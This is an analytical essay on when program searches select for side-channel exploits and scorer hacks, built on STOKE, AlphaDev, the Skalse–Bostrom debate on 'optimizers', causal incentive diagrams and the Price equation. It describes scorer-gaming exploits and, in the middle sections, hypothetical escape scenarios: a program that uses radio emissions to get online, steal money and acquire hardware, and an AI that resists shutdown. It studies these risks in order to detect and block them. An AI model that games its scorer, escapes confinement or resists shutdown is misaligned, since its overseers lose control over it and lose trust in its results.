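# When Program Search Selects for Side-Channel Exploits

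## How a program search works and how a candidate can affect the world

A program search proposes programs, runs them, scores the runs and keeps some of the programs as material for further proposals. Engineers use such searches to speed up machine code and to evolve controllers for walking robots, and mathematicians have used them to find new constructions. Each program that the search tries is a candidate. The scorer, which turns a candidate's run into a score, is usually a piece of code but sometimes a measuring instrument or a person. Because a computer is a physical machine, a running candidate also has effects that nobody intended to score. It may overwrite a file, slow down other programs on the machine, or trigger a flaw in the scorer and get a high score without doing useful work. How often such effects occur, and whether the search keeps the programs that cause them, depend on how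 it proposes, runs and scores its candidates.

### The search loop

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, searched for the fastest correct routine that sorts three numbers. Larger sorting algorithms call such routines repeatedly, so saving even one instruction is useful. Each candidate is a short sequence of processor instructions, such as copying a value from memory into a register (a storage slot inside the processor) or comparing two registers. The scorer runs each candidate on a full set of unsorted triples and compares every output with the correctly sorted one. It then penalizes slowness, measured either by counting the candidate's instructions or by timing it on real hardware. The best human routine had 18 instructions, and the search found one with 17.

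The search loop has five steps: propose a candidate, run it, score it, decide whether to keep it, and vary what has been kept to make the next proposal. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) presents a simple example called STOKE, which improves short pieces of machine code. STOKE keeps one current program and changes it at random, for example by swapping two instructions or replacing one with another. It runs the changed version on a set of test inputs, 32 by default, and computes a cost, where lower is better. The cost is the sum of the number of wrong output bits, penalties for crashes and similar faults, and an estimate of the running time. A theorem prover could check whether the program is correct on all inputs, but it can do fewer than a hundred checks a second, compared with nearly half a million test runs, so STOKE uses it only for candidates that pass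 every test.

To decide whether to keep a proposal, STOKE draws a random number p between 0 and 1 and accepts the new program if

cost(new) < cost(old) − ln(p)/β

where β is a constant that Schkufza and colleagues set at 0.1. The logarithm of p is negative, so every improvement gets in. A program that is worse by d gets in with probability e^(−βd): about 37% of the time if it costs 10 units more, under 1% if it costs 50 more. This tolerance keeps the search from getting stuck at a program that no single change improves. Other searches are stricter. OpenEvolve, an open-source engine in which a language model writes the changes, sorts its programs into cells by length and by how different their code is. As *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes the rule, a new program displaces the occupant of its cell only with a strictly higher score. Under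 either rule the search keeps or drops whole programs. Whatever else a high-scoring candidate does when it runs, the search keeps that too.

Partial credit strongly affects which programs the loop can reach. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) reports a search that evolved sorting programs from random ones. Its scorer measured how far the value at each position in the list was from the value that belonged there, so a half-sorted list earned partial credit. Schkufza and colleagues found that STOKE did only slightly better than pure random search when its scorer gave no credit for the right value in the wrong register. In the same amount of time, STOKE reached a correct program with a scorer that gave such credit. A search can likewise move towards unwanted behaviour in steps only if the early steps already raise the score.

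### Blind and informed search

The simplest way to propose programs is to list them all. Schkufza and colleagues describe an early system by Massalin that went through instruction sequences in order of length and stopped at the first one that matched the original program on the test cases. It reached sequences of 12 instructions only by limiting itself to between 10 and 15 kinds of operation. Choosing one of 15 operations for each of 12 instructions gives about 130 trillion sequences, before counting the choice of registers. For the three-number sort, Mankowitz and colleagues used brute force to prove that no correct program is shorter than 17 instructions. They had to rule out roughly 10^32 programs, which took more than three days even with rules for skipping hopeless cases. They judged the method infeasible for four numbers.

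Random mutation with selection tests only some of the possible programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares it to animal breeding. The computer copies a program, changes the copies at random, and breeds from those that do best on a fitness function, the researcher's automated measure of what is wanted. The 2011 sorting search also crossed programs by cutting two at the same point and swapping the pieces. Some systems have no fitness function. Their programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and storage, and selection depends on which programs survive.

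Enumeration and random mutation are both forms of blind search, which uses past scores but no model of the world to propose programs. It has no representation of files, networks or the scorer's code, so a proposal that touches one of them does so by accident.

An informed search gets its proposals from something that models the world, such as a language model. The loop hardly changes. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) finds the same four stages in all existing searches of this kind: store the candidates, select parents, generate new candidates, evaluate them. The generating stage differs because the model reads a parent program, reasons about how it works and writes a deliberate edit. Language models train on text about files, timers and test scripts, so they can propose an exploit using knowledge that random mutation lacks.

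AlphaDev, the system that found the 17-instruction sort, falls between the two. It trains a neural network from scratch on its own attempts, and part of that network represents what the program has done to registers and memory. Mankowitz and colleagues also ran a version that proposed changes at random, adapted from STOKE. In the worst case, AlphaDev explored 12 million programs and the random version 31 trillion, about two and a half million times as many. But when given a nearly optimal program to start from, random mutation matched AlphaDev on the simplest sorts and used less computation. AlphaDev's model covers only the processor and its memory, so it doesn't represent a program's effects on files or networks any more than random mutation does. A search that needs trillions of runs also gives rare accidents far more chances to happen.

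### What a running candidate changes

A program can be described as a function from inputs to outputs, but running it is a physical process that takes time, occupies memory, draws power, and gives off heat and faint radio noise. A running program also competes with other programs for the processor and, if the operating system allows it, can write files and open network connections. A side effect is any change that a running candidate causes beyond its declared output. Every candidate has side effects, since running it at least warms the chip, but nearly all of them are inconsequential.

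A side channel is an unintended route, physical or in software, by which a computation affects its surroundings (an outward channel) or is affected by them. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, gave an early account of outward channels in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagines a customer who gives confidential data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Even with files and messages blocked, the program could encode a few bits in the bill it sends. On a system that locks a file while some program has it open, it could signal by opening and closing files that it only has permission to read. It could also vary its ratio of computing to input and output, which another program on the same machine would detect as changes in speed. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson points out that a suitable code gets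 the message through as long as the effect is not zero. He calls routes of this kind covert channels, and doubts that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Lampson's service program can send a signal by changing its speed because an accomplice is watching for it. A candidate in a blind search has no accomplice, so a change in its speed usually has no further effect. It can have consequences if something responds to it, and in some searches the scorer does, because it measures running time. Mankowitz and colleagues found that other processes on shared machines could disturb their timings. They moved the timing to a separate service, which took 1,000 measurements of a program, each over 10,000 random inputs, and used the fifth percentile, on the assumption that most disturbances only make a run slower. STOKE mostly avoids the problem because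 it does not time its candidates during the search. Instead, it adds up a typical delay for each instruction, which gives a sum that heat and other processes cannot alter. It measures real running times only for the best few programs at the end.

An inward channel lets conditions outside the computation change what the candidate computes, so it can carry information to the candidate. The forum post *Side-channels* argues that people can close inward channels, even though outward ones are nearly impossible to close. If a machine correctly computes a deterministic function (one that always gives the same output for the same input), the result depends only on the explicit inputs, not on the machine or its surroundings. The post proposes denying the program access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness, and using error-correcting memory.

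Replies to the post challenged the word "correctly". One cited Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a confined program read data from its surroundings. The answer was that such attacks need a timer or an equivalent, which the recipe removes. The critic then suggested that rowhammer might serve as a makeshift timer, but did not claim that this particular attack would work. Rowhammer is an effect in which rapid writes to one part of memory flip bits in a neighbouring part. Cosmic rays also flip bits, but rarely. The thread gives a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and 1 to 3 million device-hours for training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. That comes to at most 0.06 expected faults over the training run, and a random fault carries almost no useful information.

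Rounding is a better objection because it needs no fault. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the rounding errors in the total differ from those of a single core, so the program's own arithmetic reveals a small amount of information about the hardware. The post's claim holds up fairly well for a sandbox (an enclosed environment for running untrusted programs) built to be deterministic, but such sandboxes are unusual, even according to the post's defence. STOKE's sandbox partly meets this condition, because it substitutes a zero when a candidate tries to read an invalid memory address.

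### Trying, keeping and spreading an exploit

An exploit is a candidate behaviour that uses a flaw in the scorer, the software or the hardware to do something the designers did not plan for. If the scorer checks only that the output is in order, for example, a sorting candidate can exploit it by returning an empty list. Escaping the sandbox and writing to another program's memory is also an exploit, whether or not it raises the candidate's score.

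A candidate that contains an exploit can harm the outside world the first time it runs. If it deletes a file, the file is gone even if the search discards the candidate a second later. Some candidates also run before they are scored. In the physics searches of *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), a coding agent edits, tests and repairs a program in its own workspace before a protected scorer outside the workspace scores the result. This protection keeps the agent from editing the scorer, but it doesn't limit what the test runs do inside the workspace.

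Whether the search keeps a program depends on the program's score and the acceptance rule. An exploit that doesn't raise the score may still survive if the rest of the program scores well, but the search will usually discard a program whose exploit lowers its score. An exploit spreads when the search uses the program containing it as a parent and later candidates inherit the code.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) recorded 121 searches by language models and found that most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. Each search ran for 100 iterations, and together they produced 10,672 distinct programs, but the chain of parents from the best program back to the starting one had a median length of only 4 steps on competitive programming tasks and 6 on mathematical ones. About 30% of the lines that the models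 added were exact copies of lines that the same search had deleted earlier, so dropping a program does not always remove its code from the search. An exploit that raises a program's score can also spread to all of the top programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) found the same exploit in all of the 69 best programs from a single run.

People who disagree about the danger of program searches are often talking about different events in this sequence. The argument from scale is about trying candidates, and holds that a search that runs enough of them will run one containing the rare exploit. The opposing argument, from a 2019 debate, is about keeping and spreading candidates, and holds that a blind search favours a side effect mainly when it improves the candidate's own score. Judging a particular search requires knowing whether anything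 a candidate does outside its declared output can change its score or survival, and how many candidates will run before chance alone produces one that does harm.

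## The argument that only effects which return to the score are favoured

The claim that a blind search favours a side effect mainly when it improves the candidate's own score comes from a dispute about "tool AI". An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines tool AI as AI that resembles a tool rather than an agent. Its proponents expect it to pose less risk. A route planner, for example, works out a route, shows it to the driver and does nothing further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that very capable software would stay so passive, given how it searches.

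### Bostrom's passage and Skalse's reply

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines software that looks for a solution to a problem its user has specified. If its methods are sophisticated enough, the software may also manage the search itself. It might start by planning which areas to explore first, which methods to use, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It needs an internal criterion for choosing a plan, and Bostrom suggests a sufficiently high probability of finding an acceptable solution in the time allowed. The plan that meets this criterion may be unorthodox. In Bostrom's example, it begins with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating potential interrupters, such as human beings.

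Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, quotes this passage and objects that it conflates two ideas. Filan (2021) credits Skalse and four others with writing *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper on trained systems that run their own searches. The group already knew of the distinction while writing that paper, and Skalse does not claim to have noticed it first.

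"Optimizer" can mean a system that runs an optimization algorithm, such as a linear program solver, which maximizes or minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, or a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It can also mean a system that reliably pushes its environment in a certain direction, as a human being does. Skalse calls these "optimizer_1" and "optimizer_2", and proposes "goal-directed" as a better word for the second. This report uses the plainer terms "solver" and "goal-directed system".

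A system can run an optimization algorithm without systematically steering its environment, and the reverse is also possible. If someone connects a linear program solver to the controls of a simulated world, there is no reason to expect its outputs to push that world in any particular direction, unless the connection is unusually clever. Conversely, a simple reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns from rewards) may only look up the best-rewarded action for each situation in a table. After enough training it steers its environment quite systematically, but it runs no optimization algorithm internally.

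Skalse objects that Bostrom begins with a powerful solver and ends with a goal-directed system, without explaining how one becomes the other. Skalse knows of no good argument that more power alone makes a solver goal-directed. A system can run an optimization algorithm without choosing its outputs for their effect on the world.

The gap in Bostrom's passage is narrower than Skalse suggests, because Bostrom's criterion mentions time. More hardware and fewer interruptions make the software more likely to finish before its deadline, so the alarming plan to secure them scores well on that criterion. But the example still needs two things that a linear program solver lacks: candidate plans that include actions in the world, and a way to predict or test what those actions would do.

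### Changing the surroundings and optimizing them

Skalse anticipates the objection that a computer has no sharp boundary between inside and outside, so a solver is just a goal-directed system whose target happens to lie within the machine. He answers by comparing a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. They differ in kind rather than in power, since the first may be the better solver.

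A commenter on Skalse's post pressed the objection anyway. A SAT solver, as its designer describes it, consists of variables V, logical conditions P and an algorithm A. A computer runs a physical version of the algorithm, C(A), which acts on the physical states C(V) and C(P) that stand for the variables and conditions. People say that the machine has solved the problem because its physical states correspond to the mathematical ones, but the machine could maintain that correspondence while also doing something else. The commenter concludes that every solver is already a goal-directed system acting on the matter around it, and that engineers have only confined it to a small part of the world. That confinement could fail through unintended side effects, or because the system gradually comes to act on more of the world.

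Skalse accepts that a solver can be viewed this way, but thinks the view is often misleading. He would examine case by case whether the distinction "leaks" in a particular system. The critic replied that the leak is never zero. That is true of any running program, but a leak of this sort doesn't make the program goal-directed. Another commenter, puzzled about what counts as a solver's environment, imagined rigging a machine so that starting any solver causes a power surge and blows a fuse. Every solver run on that machine would change its surroundings, but none would select its output to blow the fuse.

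A commenter called ofer used a different example to separate a solver's strength from its effects. A box containing an arbitrarily large computer that runs a brute-force search on some formal problem contains an arbitrarily strong solver, but it may contain nothing goal-directed. The commenter wanted a quick way to say that the matter in a box carries out a certain computation and does nothing else of interest, and noted that fitting this description would not make the box safe.

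ofer later edited the comment to add that, for some problems, evaluating a solution might itself execute a goal-directed system. In a program search this is more than a curiosity, because the usual way to evaluate a candidate is to run it. Compare the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Scoring a proposed route means adding up distances, and a route can't do anything while the scorer adds. A program under test controls the processor. A brute-force program search can therefore be a plain solver while one of its candidates is not.

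One commenter agreed with Skalse that a solver won't generally turn itself into a goal-directed system, but pointed out that a training procedure can turn it into one. The commenter thought it very likely that training will often produce a solver early on and a goal-directed system later, and Skalse agreed. His argument therefore shows that we can't infer that a system will act on the world just because it is a powerful solver. It doesn't settle what an outer search may build, which depends on what that search rewards.

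### Where the feedback comes from

Another participant in the thread granted that a solver might come to act on the world if it gets its feedback from the world, but asked how that could apply to a hill climber (a search that keeps whichever small change improves its result) that receives a map of cities and looks for a short route. The critic answered that all feedback is about the real world, because a computation cannot exist anywhere else.

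The reply to this comes closest to stating the feedback-loop condition. Running a computer inevitably changes its environment, but optimizing the environment means systematically bringing it into a particular state. Feedback from inside the computer rewards only states inside the computer, so only the computer gets optimized. The commenter saw this as a possible safeguard that does not depend on better hardware.

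The distinction between effects inside and outside the computer is too coarse. A candidate's score is held in the computer's memory, so a candidate that overwrites its own score produces an internal state that the search rewards, but it also breaks the scorer. An effect outside the machine can also change the score, for instance if a candidate disturbs another computer that the scorer relies on. A more accurate concept is a feedback path, meaning a causal route from a candidate's side effect back to that candidate's score or survival in the search. The feedback-loop condition is the claim that a blind search favours a side effect mainly when such a path exists.

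Biological evolution fits this description. A commenter suggested that people believe in Bostrom's jump because they generalize from evolution, which ran as usual for a very long time until one of its products landed on the moon. Skalse replied that evolution selects organisms for their ability to change their environment, not for their ability to solve formal problems, so it isn't clear when the generalization holds. Finding food or building a shelter directly helps an animal survive and leave more offspring. A search that scores routes by total distance gives its candidates no comparable benefit for changing their environment.

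### The search for the fastest program

The best counterexample in the thread starts from a task that looks purely mathematical. Suppose that an optimizer has to solve some problem, so it predicts which of the possible programs would produce the answer soonest and runs that one. The program might drive current through the computer so that the circuits emit radio waves, and use these to send a message to a nearby wireless router. Once online, it could break into a bank account, buy better hardware and have someone deliver it and plug it in. It would then calculate the answer on the new hardware and finish earlier than if it had started at once on the old. The commenter adds that such a program changes the world only to solve the original problem faster, and does not try to put the solution into practice.

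This example supports the feedback-loop condition. The search favours the side effects (the radio signal, the theft, the purchase) only because they shorten the time to the answer, which the search scores. The commenter makes the same point by noting that scoring programs with a fixed function that estimates speed, instead of speed itself, would remove this particular leak. The example also shows that even a mathematical task can have a feedback path, because the time needed to reach the answer depends on the hardware even though the answer does not.

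It is less clear how far the example applies to a blind search, because the optimizer in it predicts which program will be quickest and so needs a model of routers, banks and deliveries. Skalse made a related point in reply: a superintelligent system may contain an optimization algorithm that is not itself superintelligent and has no access to the system's model of the world. The other side answered that the algorithm would not need access, because the program it finds could use its own hardware as a sensor and build a world model for itself. That is possible in principle, but a blind search would first have to find such a program by accident. A program that only emits radio signals is slower than one that just calculates, so the early steps would lower the score. Any benefit would also arrive too late for most scorers, since new hardware takes days to deliver and a typical test run lasts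 well under a second.

Effects that return to the score in fewer steps are much easier for the search to find. On a shared machine, a candidate that happened to shut down a competing program could run faster immediately, without any theft or planning, and the gain would show up in the same run that the scorer is timing.

### The argument in premises

Nobody in the thread set the argument out in full, but its parts fit together as follows:

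1. A blind search keeps candidates and builds on them only according to their scores or, where there is no scorer, according to which programs survive.
2. A blind search has no model of the world, so it never proposes a candidate because of the side effects that candidate would have.
3. A side effect can change a candidate's score or survival only through a feedback path.
4. Therefore a blind search does not favour a side effect that has no feedback path.

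People who consider mathematical searches harmless usually go further, and rely on one more premise:

5. A search on a purely mathematical task has no feedback path that runs through the outside world.
6. Therefore such a search does not favour any effect on the outside world.

"Favour" has a narrow meaning here, which a small calculation makes clearer. Take a search with STOKE's acceptance rule, under which a change that raises the cost by d gets in with probability e^(−βd). Suppose that each proposal has a probability a of adding a certain side effect when the program lacks it, and a probability r of removing it when the program has it, and that nothing else about the cost changes. If the side effect has no influence on the cost, the search accepts every addition and every removal. In the long run the current program then has the side effect for this share of the time:

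a / (a + r)

If a is one in a million and r is one in a hundred, the share is about 0.01%. Now suppose that there is a feedback path, and that the side effect lowers the cost by d. The search still accepts every addition, but it accepts a removal only with probability e^(−βd), so the share becomes

a / (a + r·e^(−βd))

With β at STOKE's value of 0.1, a saving of 50 units raises the share to about 1.5%, and a saving of 100 units to about 69%. The probabilities of proposing and removing the side effect stay the same throughout, so the feedback path alone accounts for the side effect going from rare to usual.

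A side effect without a feedback path can still become common by hitchhiking, which means spreading because it is in the same program as something that raises the score. This is why the condition includes the word "mainly". Hitchhiking doesn't count as favouring, because the search would have been just as likely to keep the program without the side effect.

The critics in the thread reject different parts of this argument. The commenter who considers every solver a goal-directed system denies premise 5 because, in their view, no feedback is purely mathematical. This objection is too general to prove much, since it doesn't identify an outside effect that would raise any candidate's score. The fastest-program example also counts against premise 5, and it does identify such an effect. It applies to any search that measures time, but it doesn't refute premise 5 for a search that scores a route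 only by its length and computes that length correctly.

Bostrom's passage conflicts with premise 2, since his software draws up plans and judges how likely they are to succeed. Viliam, another commenter, rejects the same premise for the systems that people will most want to build. An AI that looks for a cancer cure is more useful if it can foresee that a cure would be painful, ruinously expensive or offensive to the public. But the more it can foresee, the more likely it is to recognize that being turned off five minutes too early would prevent a cure, which would give it a reason to avoid being turned off. Skalse found it plausible that a system producing such plans would be goal-directed, and saw no conflict with his distinction. He had argued only that people should notice when they move from one idea to the other, not that a supposed solver could never turn out to be goal-directed.

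A further comment denies premise 2 for a system that seems to have no contact with the world and learns by predicting hidden parts of a fixed set of data. If it learns enough, it might work out that it is a program running on a computer, and guess that its own operations could affect the data it receives, for example by sending out radio signals. Depending on how it chooses its predictions, it could then begin to choose them for their later effects on itself. The commenter was not very confident of this. Even in this case, the effect influences the system's choices because it returns through the data. A model of the world allows a system to anticipate a feedback path that it has never tried, whereas a blind search must first try the path by chance. A model can also propose a side effect for reasons unrelated to the score, such as imitating code from its training data, so the argument would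 need to be modified to apply to informed search.

ofer's edit denies none of the premises. It concerns the harm that a candidate can do on its first run, which the conclusion does not cover. The argument from scale, which the pseudonymous writer Veedrac makes, also lies outside the conclusion, so it and the feedback-loop condition can both be true. Nobody in the thread disputes premise 1, and premise 3 follows from the definition of a feedback path. For a blind search, then, most of the real disagreement is about premise 5 and about how many candidates will run.

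### Working strategies without a model

A search can exploit the world without having a model of it. Rohin, another commenter, came close to denying this when he suggested that the two senses of "optimizer" differ in whether the optimizer has knowledge about its environment. His example was a SAT solver that receives a formula describing how the world works and has to find actions that achieve some goal. He thought such a solver would look like a goal-directed system. When someone asked about a solver that finds the plan but doesn't carry it out, he said that it felt more like an ordinary solver. Any danger in that case comes through the declared output, because a person reads the plan and acts on it. The feedback-loop condition applies only to side effects, so it doesn't rule out harm from what people do with a search's answers.

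One of the last commenters in the thread corrected Rohin's suggestion. They wrote that an algorithm may end up behaving like a goal-directed system as long as it contains any "black-box" part that is optimizing for performance, because that part can pick up any strategy that works, even with no representation of its environment. In the commenter's terms, it may have a good policy (a way of acting that gets results) without a good model (a representation of why it gets them).

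This is how a blind search would keep an exploit. Neither the search nor the candidate that shuts down a competing program has any representation of the competition. The scorer records a shorter time, and under premise 1 that is enough for the search to keep the candidate and build on it. "Any strategy that works" is too broad for random mutation, which can only find strategies through a lucky proposal or a series of steps that don't worsen the score. Within those limits, the lack of a world model makes an exploit slower to find but doesn't stop the search from keeping one that improves the score once it has been proposed.

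## Finding which side effects can return to the score

The same side effect can have a feedback path in one search and none in another, so someone who judges a search has to look for the path in that search. One way is to run a candidate many times as usual and record how often the search keeps it. Then prevent the effect, leave everything else as it was, and repeat the runs. This blocking test compares two probabilities:

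P(search keeps the candidate, effect occurs) − P(search keeps the candidate, effect prevented)

If the difference is zero, the effect doesn't return to the score. If it is positive, the search favours the effect, and if it is negative, the search tends to discard candidates that cause it.

Removing a side effect without changing anything else takes some care. Suppose a sorting candidate writes a file and the scorer times each run. Deleting the instruction that writes the file would make the candidate faster, so its score would improve for a reason unrelated to the file's contents. Letting the instruction run for its usual time but discarding the data avoids this problem. The length of the comparison also matters, because a file that does nothing for the candidate that wrote it may still help that candidate's descendants two rounds later.

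Noise also limits what an engineer can learn from such runs. Distinguishing a 51% chance of survival from a 50% chance by the usual statistical standards takes about 40,000 runs of each version. An engineer can sometimes prove from a causal diagram that the difference is exactly zero, which is impossible with any number of runs.

### Tracing the path on a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work with causal influence diagrams. In these, arrows connect a decision, the things that the decision may affect, and a utility, which is the quantity that the system should maximize. They define an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X through a comparison much like the blocking test. Let the system make its best decision, and let that decision have all its normal consequences, except that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. The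 incentive exists if, for every optimal way of deciding,

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where E[U] is the expected utility. Their theorem states that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, runs from the decision through X to the utility. In a program search, the decision corresponds to the choice of a candidate, X to the side effect, and the utility to the candidate's score or survival.

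Their example is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns a reward for each click. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may earn more by changing those opinions. For instance, it might stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. If the reward depends instead on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, changing those opinions no longer affects the reward. The suggestion in the *Two senses of “optimizer”* thread to score programs by a fixed estimate of speed removes an arrow in the same way, since new hardware doesn't change the estimate.

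A side effect can return to the score only if candidates can change it and it can change the score. The processor's clock rate affects the score, since a candidate would score better on a faster processor, but this is harmless if no candidate can change the clock rate. Every candidate produces heat, but most scorers don't respond to it. Everitt and colleagues note that all optimal policies may even affect some variable in the same way without any incentive to do so, because that variable doesn't influence utility.

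The theorem shows that an effect with no path to the utility cannot change it, whatever the numbers are. The proof covers any policy, so this also applies to the candidates in a blind search, which are rarely optimal. If there is a path, an incentive is possible but not guaranteed, and its strength depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reaches the same restriction for intentions: an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility.

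Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal relationships, and that such diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. Both limitations affect program searches. Before researchers discovered Spectre and rowhammer, nobody would have drawn the arrows for these flaws. A candidate that opens a network connection also adds arrows that weren't there when its run began. The absence of a path is therefore good evidence that a side effect can't return to the score only if the machine is simple or closed enough for someone to list its causal relationships.

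### Selection of an effect and selection for it

An effect can be common among the winners of a search without having helped any of them win. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait, which occurs when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, from selection of a trait, which occurs when the organisms that have it are fitter on average, for whatever reason. Sober's example is a toy that sorts marbles through a filter with round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red and all the square ones have other colours, so only red marbles get through. There is selection of red marbles, but the toy selects for roundness and not for redness. Applying the blocking test to colour would mean painting a round marble green, and it would still fall through.

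The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there are no laws about which traits selection favours, because being large helps some creatures and being small helps others. Sober answers that a proper law mentions the environment. The same applies to program search, where the scorer is a large part of the environment. For example, shutting down a competing process can help a candidate if the scorer measures time, but not if it counts instructions. Someone who changes the scorer therefore has to look for feedback paths again.

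The Price equation shows how selection of an effect turns into spread. In the form that Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, discuss, the change in a trait's average over one round is

Δz = Cov(wᵢ/w, zᵢ) + E(wᵢδᵢ)/w

For a side effect, zᵢ is 1 if program i has the effect and 0 if it doesn't, so the average z is the share of programs with the effect. Program i leaves wᵢ copies, and w is the average number of copies. The first term, a covariance, is positive when programs with the effect leave more copies than programs without it. The last term accounts for imperfect copying, where δᵢ is the difference in z between program i and the average of its copies.

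Suppose 10 of the 1,000 programs in a store have the effect. If the effect makes no difference to copying and copies are faithful, both terms are zero on average and the expected share stays at 1%. In any single search, the share drifts by chance. If the store stays at 1,000 programs and nothing new comes in, eventually either all or none will have the effect. Because the expected share stays at 1%, the effect spreads to every program in 1% of such searches and disappears in the other 99%.

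Suppose that programs with the effect leave two copies each and the others leave one. After one round there are 20 programs with the effect and 990 without, so the share with the effect is 1.98%. It then rises to 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9%, 24.4%, 39.3% and, in the seventh round, 56.4%. A much weaker advantage has the same result if the search runs long enough. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51%, the difference that took 40,000 runs to detect, gives programs with the effect 2% more copies per round, so their share grows from 1% to one half in about 230 rounds.

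Copying errors slow this spread. If one copy in ten loses the effect, the first round of doubling leaves 18 programs with the effect instead of 20, and their share is 1.78%. An effect that doubles copying can spread from a small share of programs only if fewer than half of its copies lose it. An exploit that almost any mutation breaks may therefore fail to spread even though it has a feedback path.

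### Effects that come along for the ride

The covariance in the Price equation doesn't depend on why the programs with the effect leave more copies. Suppose the 10 programs also share a faster inner loop, which alone doubles their copying, and the side effect does nothing. As long as the loop and the side effect stay together, the side effect spreads as before and passes one half in the seventh round. The word "mainly" in the feedback-loop condition allows for this hitchhiking. The blocking test distinguishes it from the case where the side effect itself increases copying. Preventing the side effect still leaves these programs with two copies each, while replacing the fast loop with the ordinary one reduces them to one.

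In biology it is harder to separate a cause from whatever merely accompanies it. Okasha and Otsuka point out that a trait and fitness may be correlated because they share a cause, so the Price equation measures the effect of selection only under added causal assumptions. They propose asking what would have happened if all individuals had been equally fit, with everything else unchanged. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, considers this counterfactual poorly justified and argues that hidden common causes can make the effects impossible to estimate. The dispute matters less for program searches, because an engineer can run the same program on the same inputs with and without the side effect instead of inferring the difference from a population's history.

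Breeders have a version of the same distinction. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the change in one trait, when selection acts on two, as

R₁ = V₁β₁ + V₁₂β₂

Here β₁ is the change in fitness when trait 1 alone changes, V₁ is the inherited variation in that trait, and V₁₂ is the inherited covariance between the two traits. If β₁ is zero, trait 1 fails the blocking test, but it still changes by V₁₂β₂ because the two traits covary.

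How long such a tie lasts depends on how the search makes new programs. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* credits Maynard Smith and Haigh with the name "genetic hitchhiking". In species that mix their parents' genes, a favoured mutation may carry only a small part of the genome with it, but in bacteria it can carry the whole chromosome. STOKE and OpenEvolve copy whole programs, as bacteria copy whole chromosomes. A search that cuts and recombines programs, like the 2011 sorting search, can separate a useful loop from a useless side effect, though less often if the two are close together in the code.

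Hitchhiking also happens in searches over plain strings of bits. *Learning to Generate Genotypes with Neural Networks* (2016) describes a test problem called Royal Road, which divides 128 bits into 16 blocks of eight and awards points for a block only when all eight bits are right. The problem's inventors meant it to suit genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good solutions, but wrong bits elsewhere in the string spread along with the completed blocks and slowed the search.

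A passenger can even be mildly harmful. In *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*, Chun and Fay (2011) found that regions with signs of recent hitchhiking contained fewer neutral variants than other regions but about as many harmful ones. They conclude that selection for a useful mutation removes some harmful variants and makes others more common. Likewise, a side effect that slows a program slightly can survive alongside an improvement that saves more time.

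However, hitchhiking does not make a search produce neutral effects more often. *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* reports an experiment on adaptation to heat in which neutral mutations became universal by hitchhiking. Every genome collects neutral mutations at the same rate, whether or not it later gains a useful one, so neutral mutations should become universal at the rate they arise. Similarly, the final program of a blind search should contain about as many neutral side effects as random proposals have put into its line of ancestors. An effect with a feedback path can be far more common than random proposals alone would make it.

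### Measured running time

Measured time is the most direct feedback path to look for. If the score depends on run time, anything that shortens a candidate's run improves its score, including shutting down a competing process or taking memory that other programs need. An engineer can apply the blocking test by restoring the competing load and timing the candidate again.

How complicated such an exploit can be depends on how the search trades off program length against speed. Levin search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, makes this trade-off explicit. It enumerates programs for a problem whose solutions are easy to check. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) presents a version in which every program q has a probability P(q) fixed in advance. The search sets a limit T and runs each program for at most P(q)·T. If no program solves the problem, it doubles T and tries again.

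Let a program that is l bits long have probability 2^(−l), so that each additional bit halves it. A program that needs time t to solve the problem can finish only when

t < 2^(−l)·T, which is the same as T > 2^l·t

As T grows, the program with the smallest value of 2^l·t is the first to get enough time. Because T doubles, programs with similar values may become eligible in the same phase. *Frontier Search* (Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues) describes a version that avoids this by running all programs in parallel and giving each a share of the time proportional to 2^(−l), so they finish in exactly the order of 2^l·t.

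Now compare an honest solution of length l and time t with an exploit that is 20 bits longer and takes time t′. The exploit comes first only if

2^(l+20)·t′ < 2^l·t, so t′ < t/2^20 = t/1,048,576

The exploit has to run about a million times faster than the honest program. If the honest program takes 12 days, the exploit has to finish in about a second.

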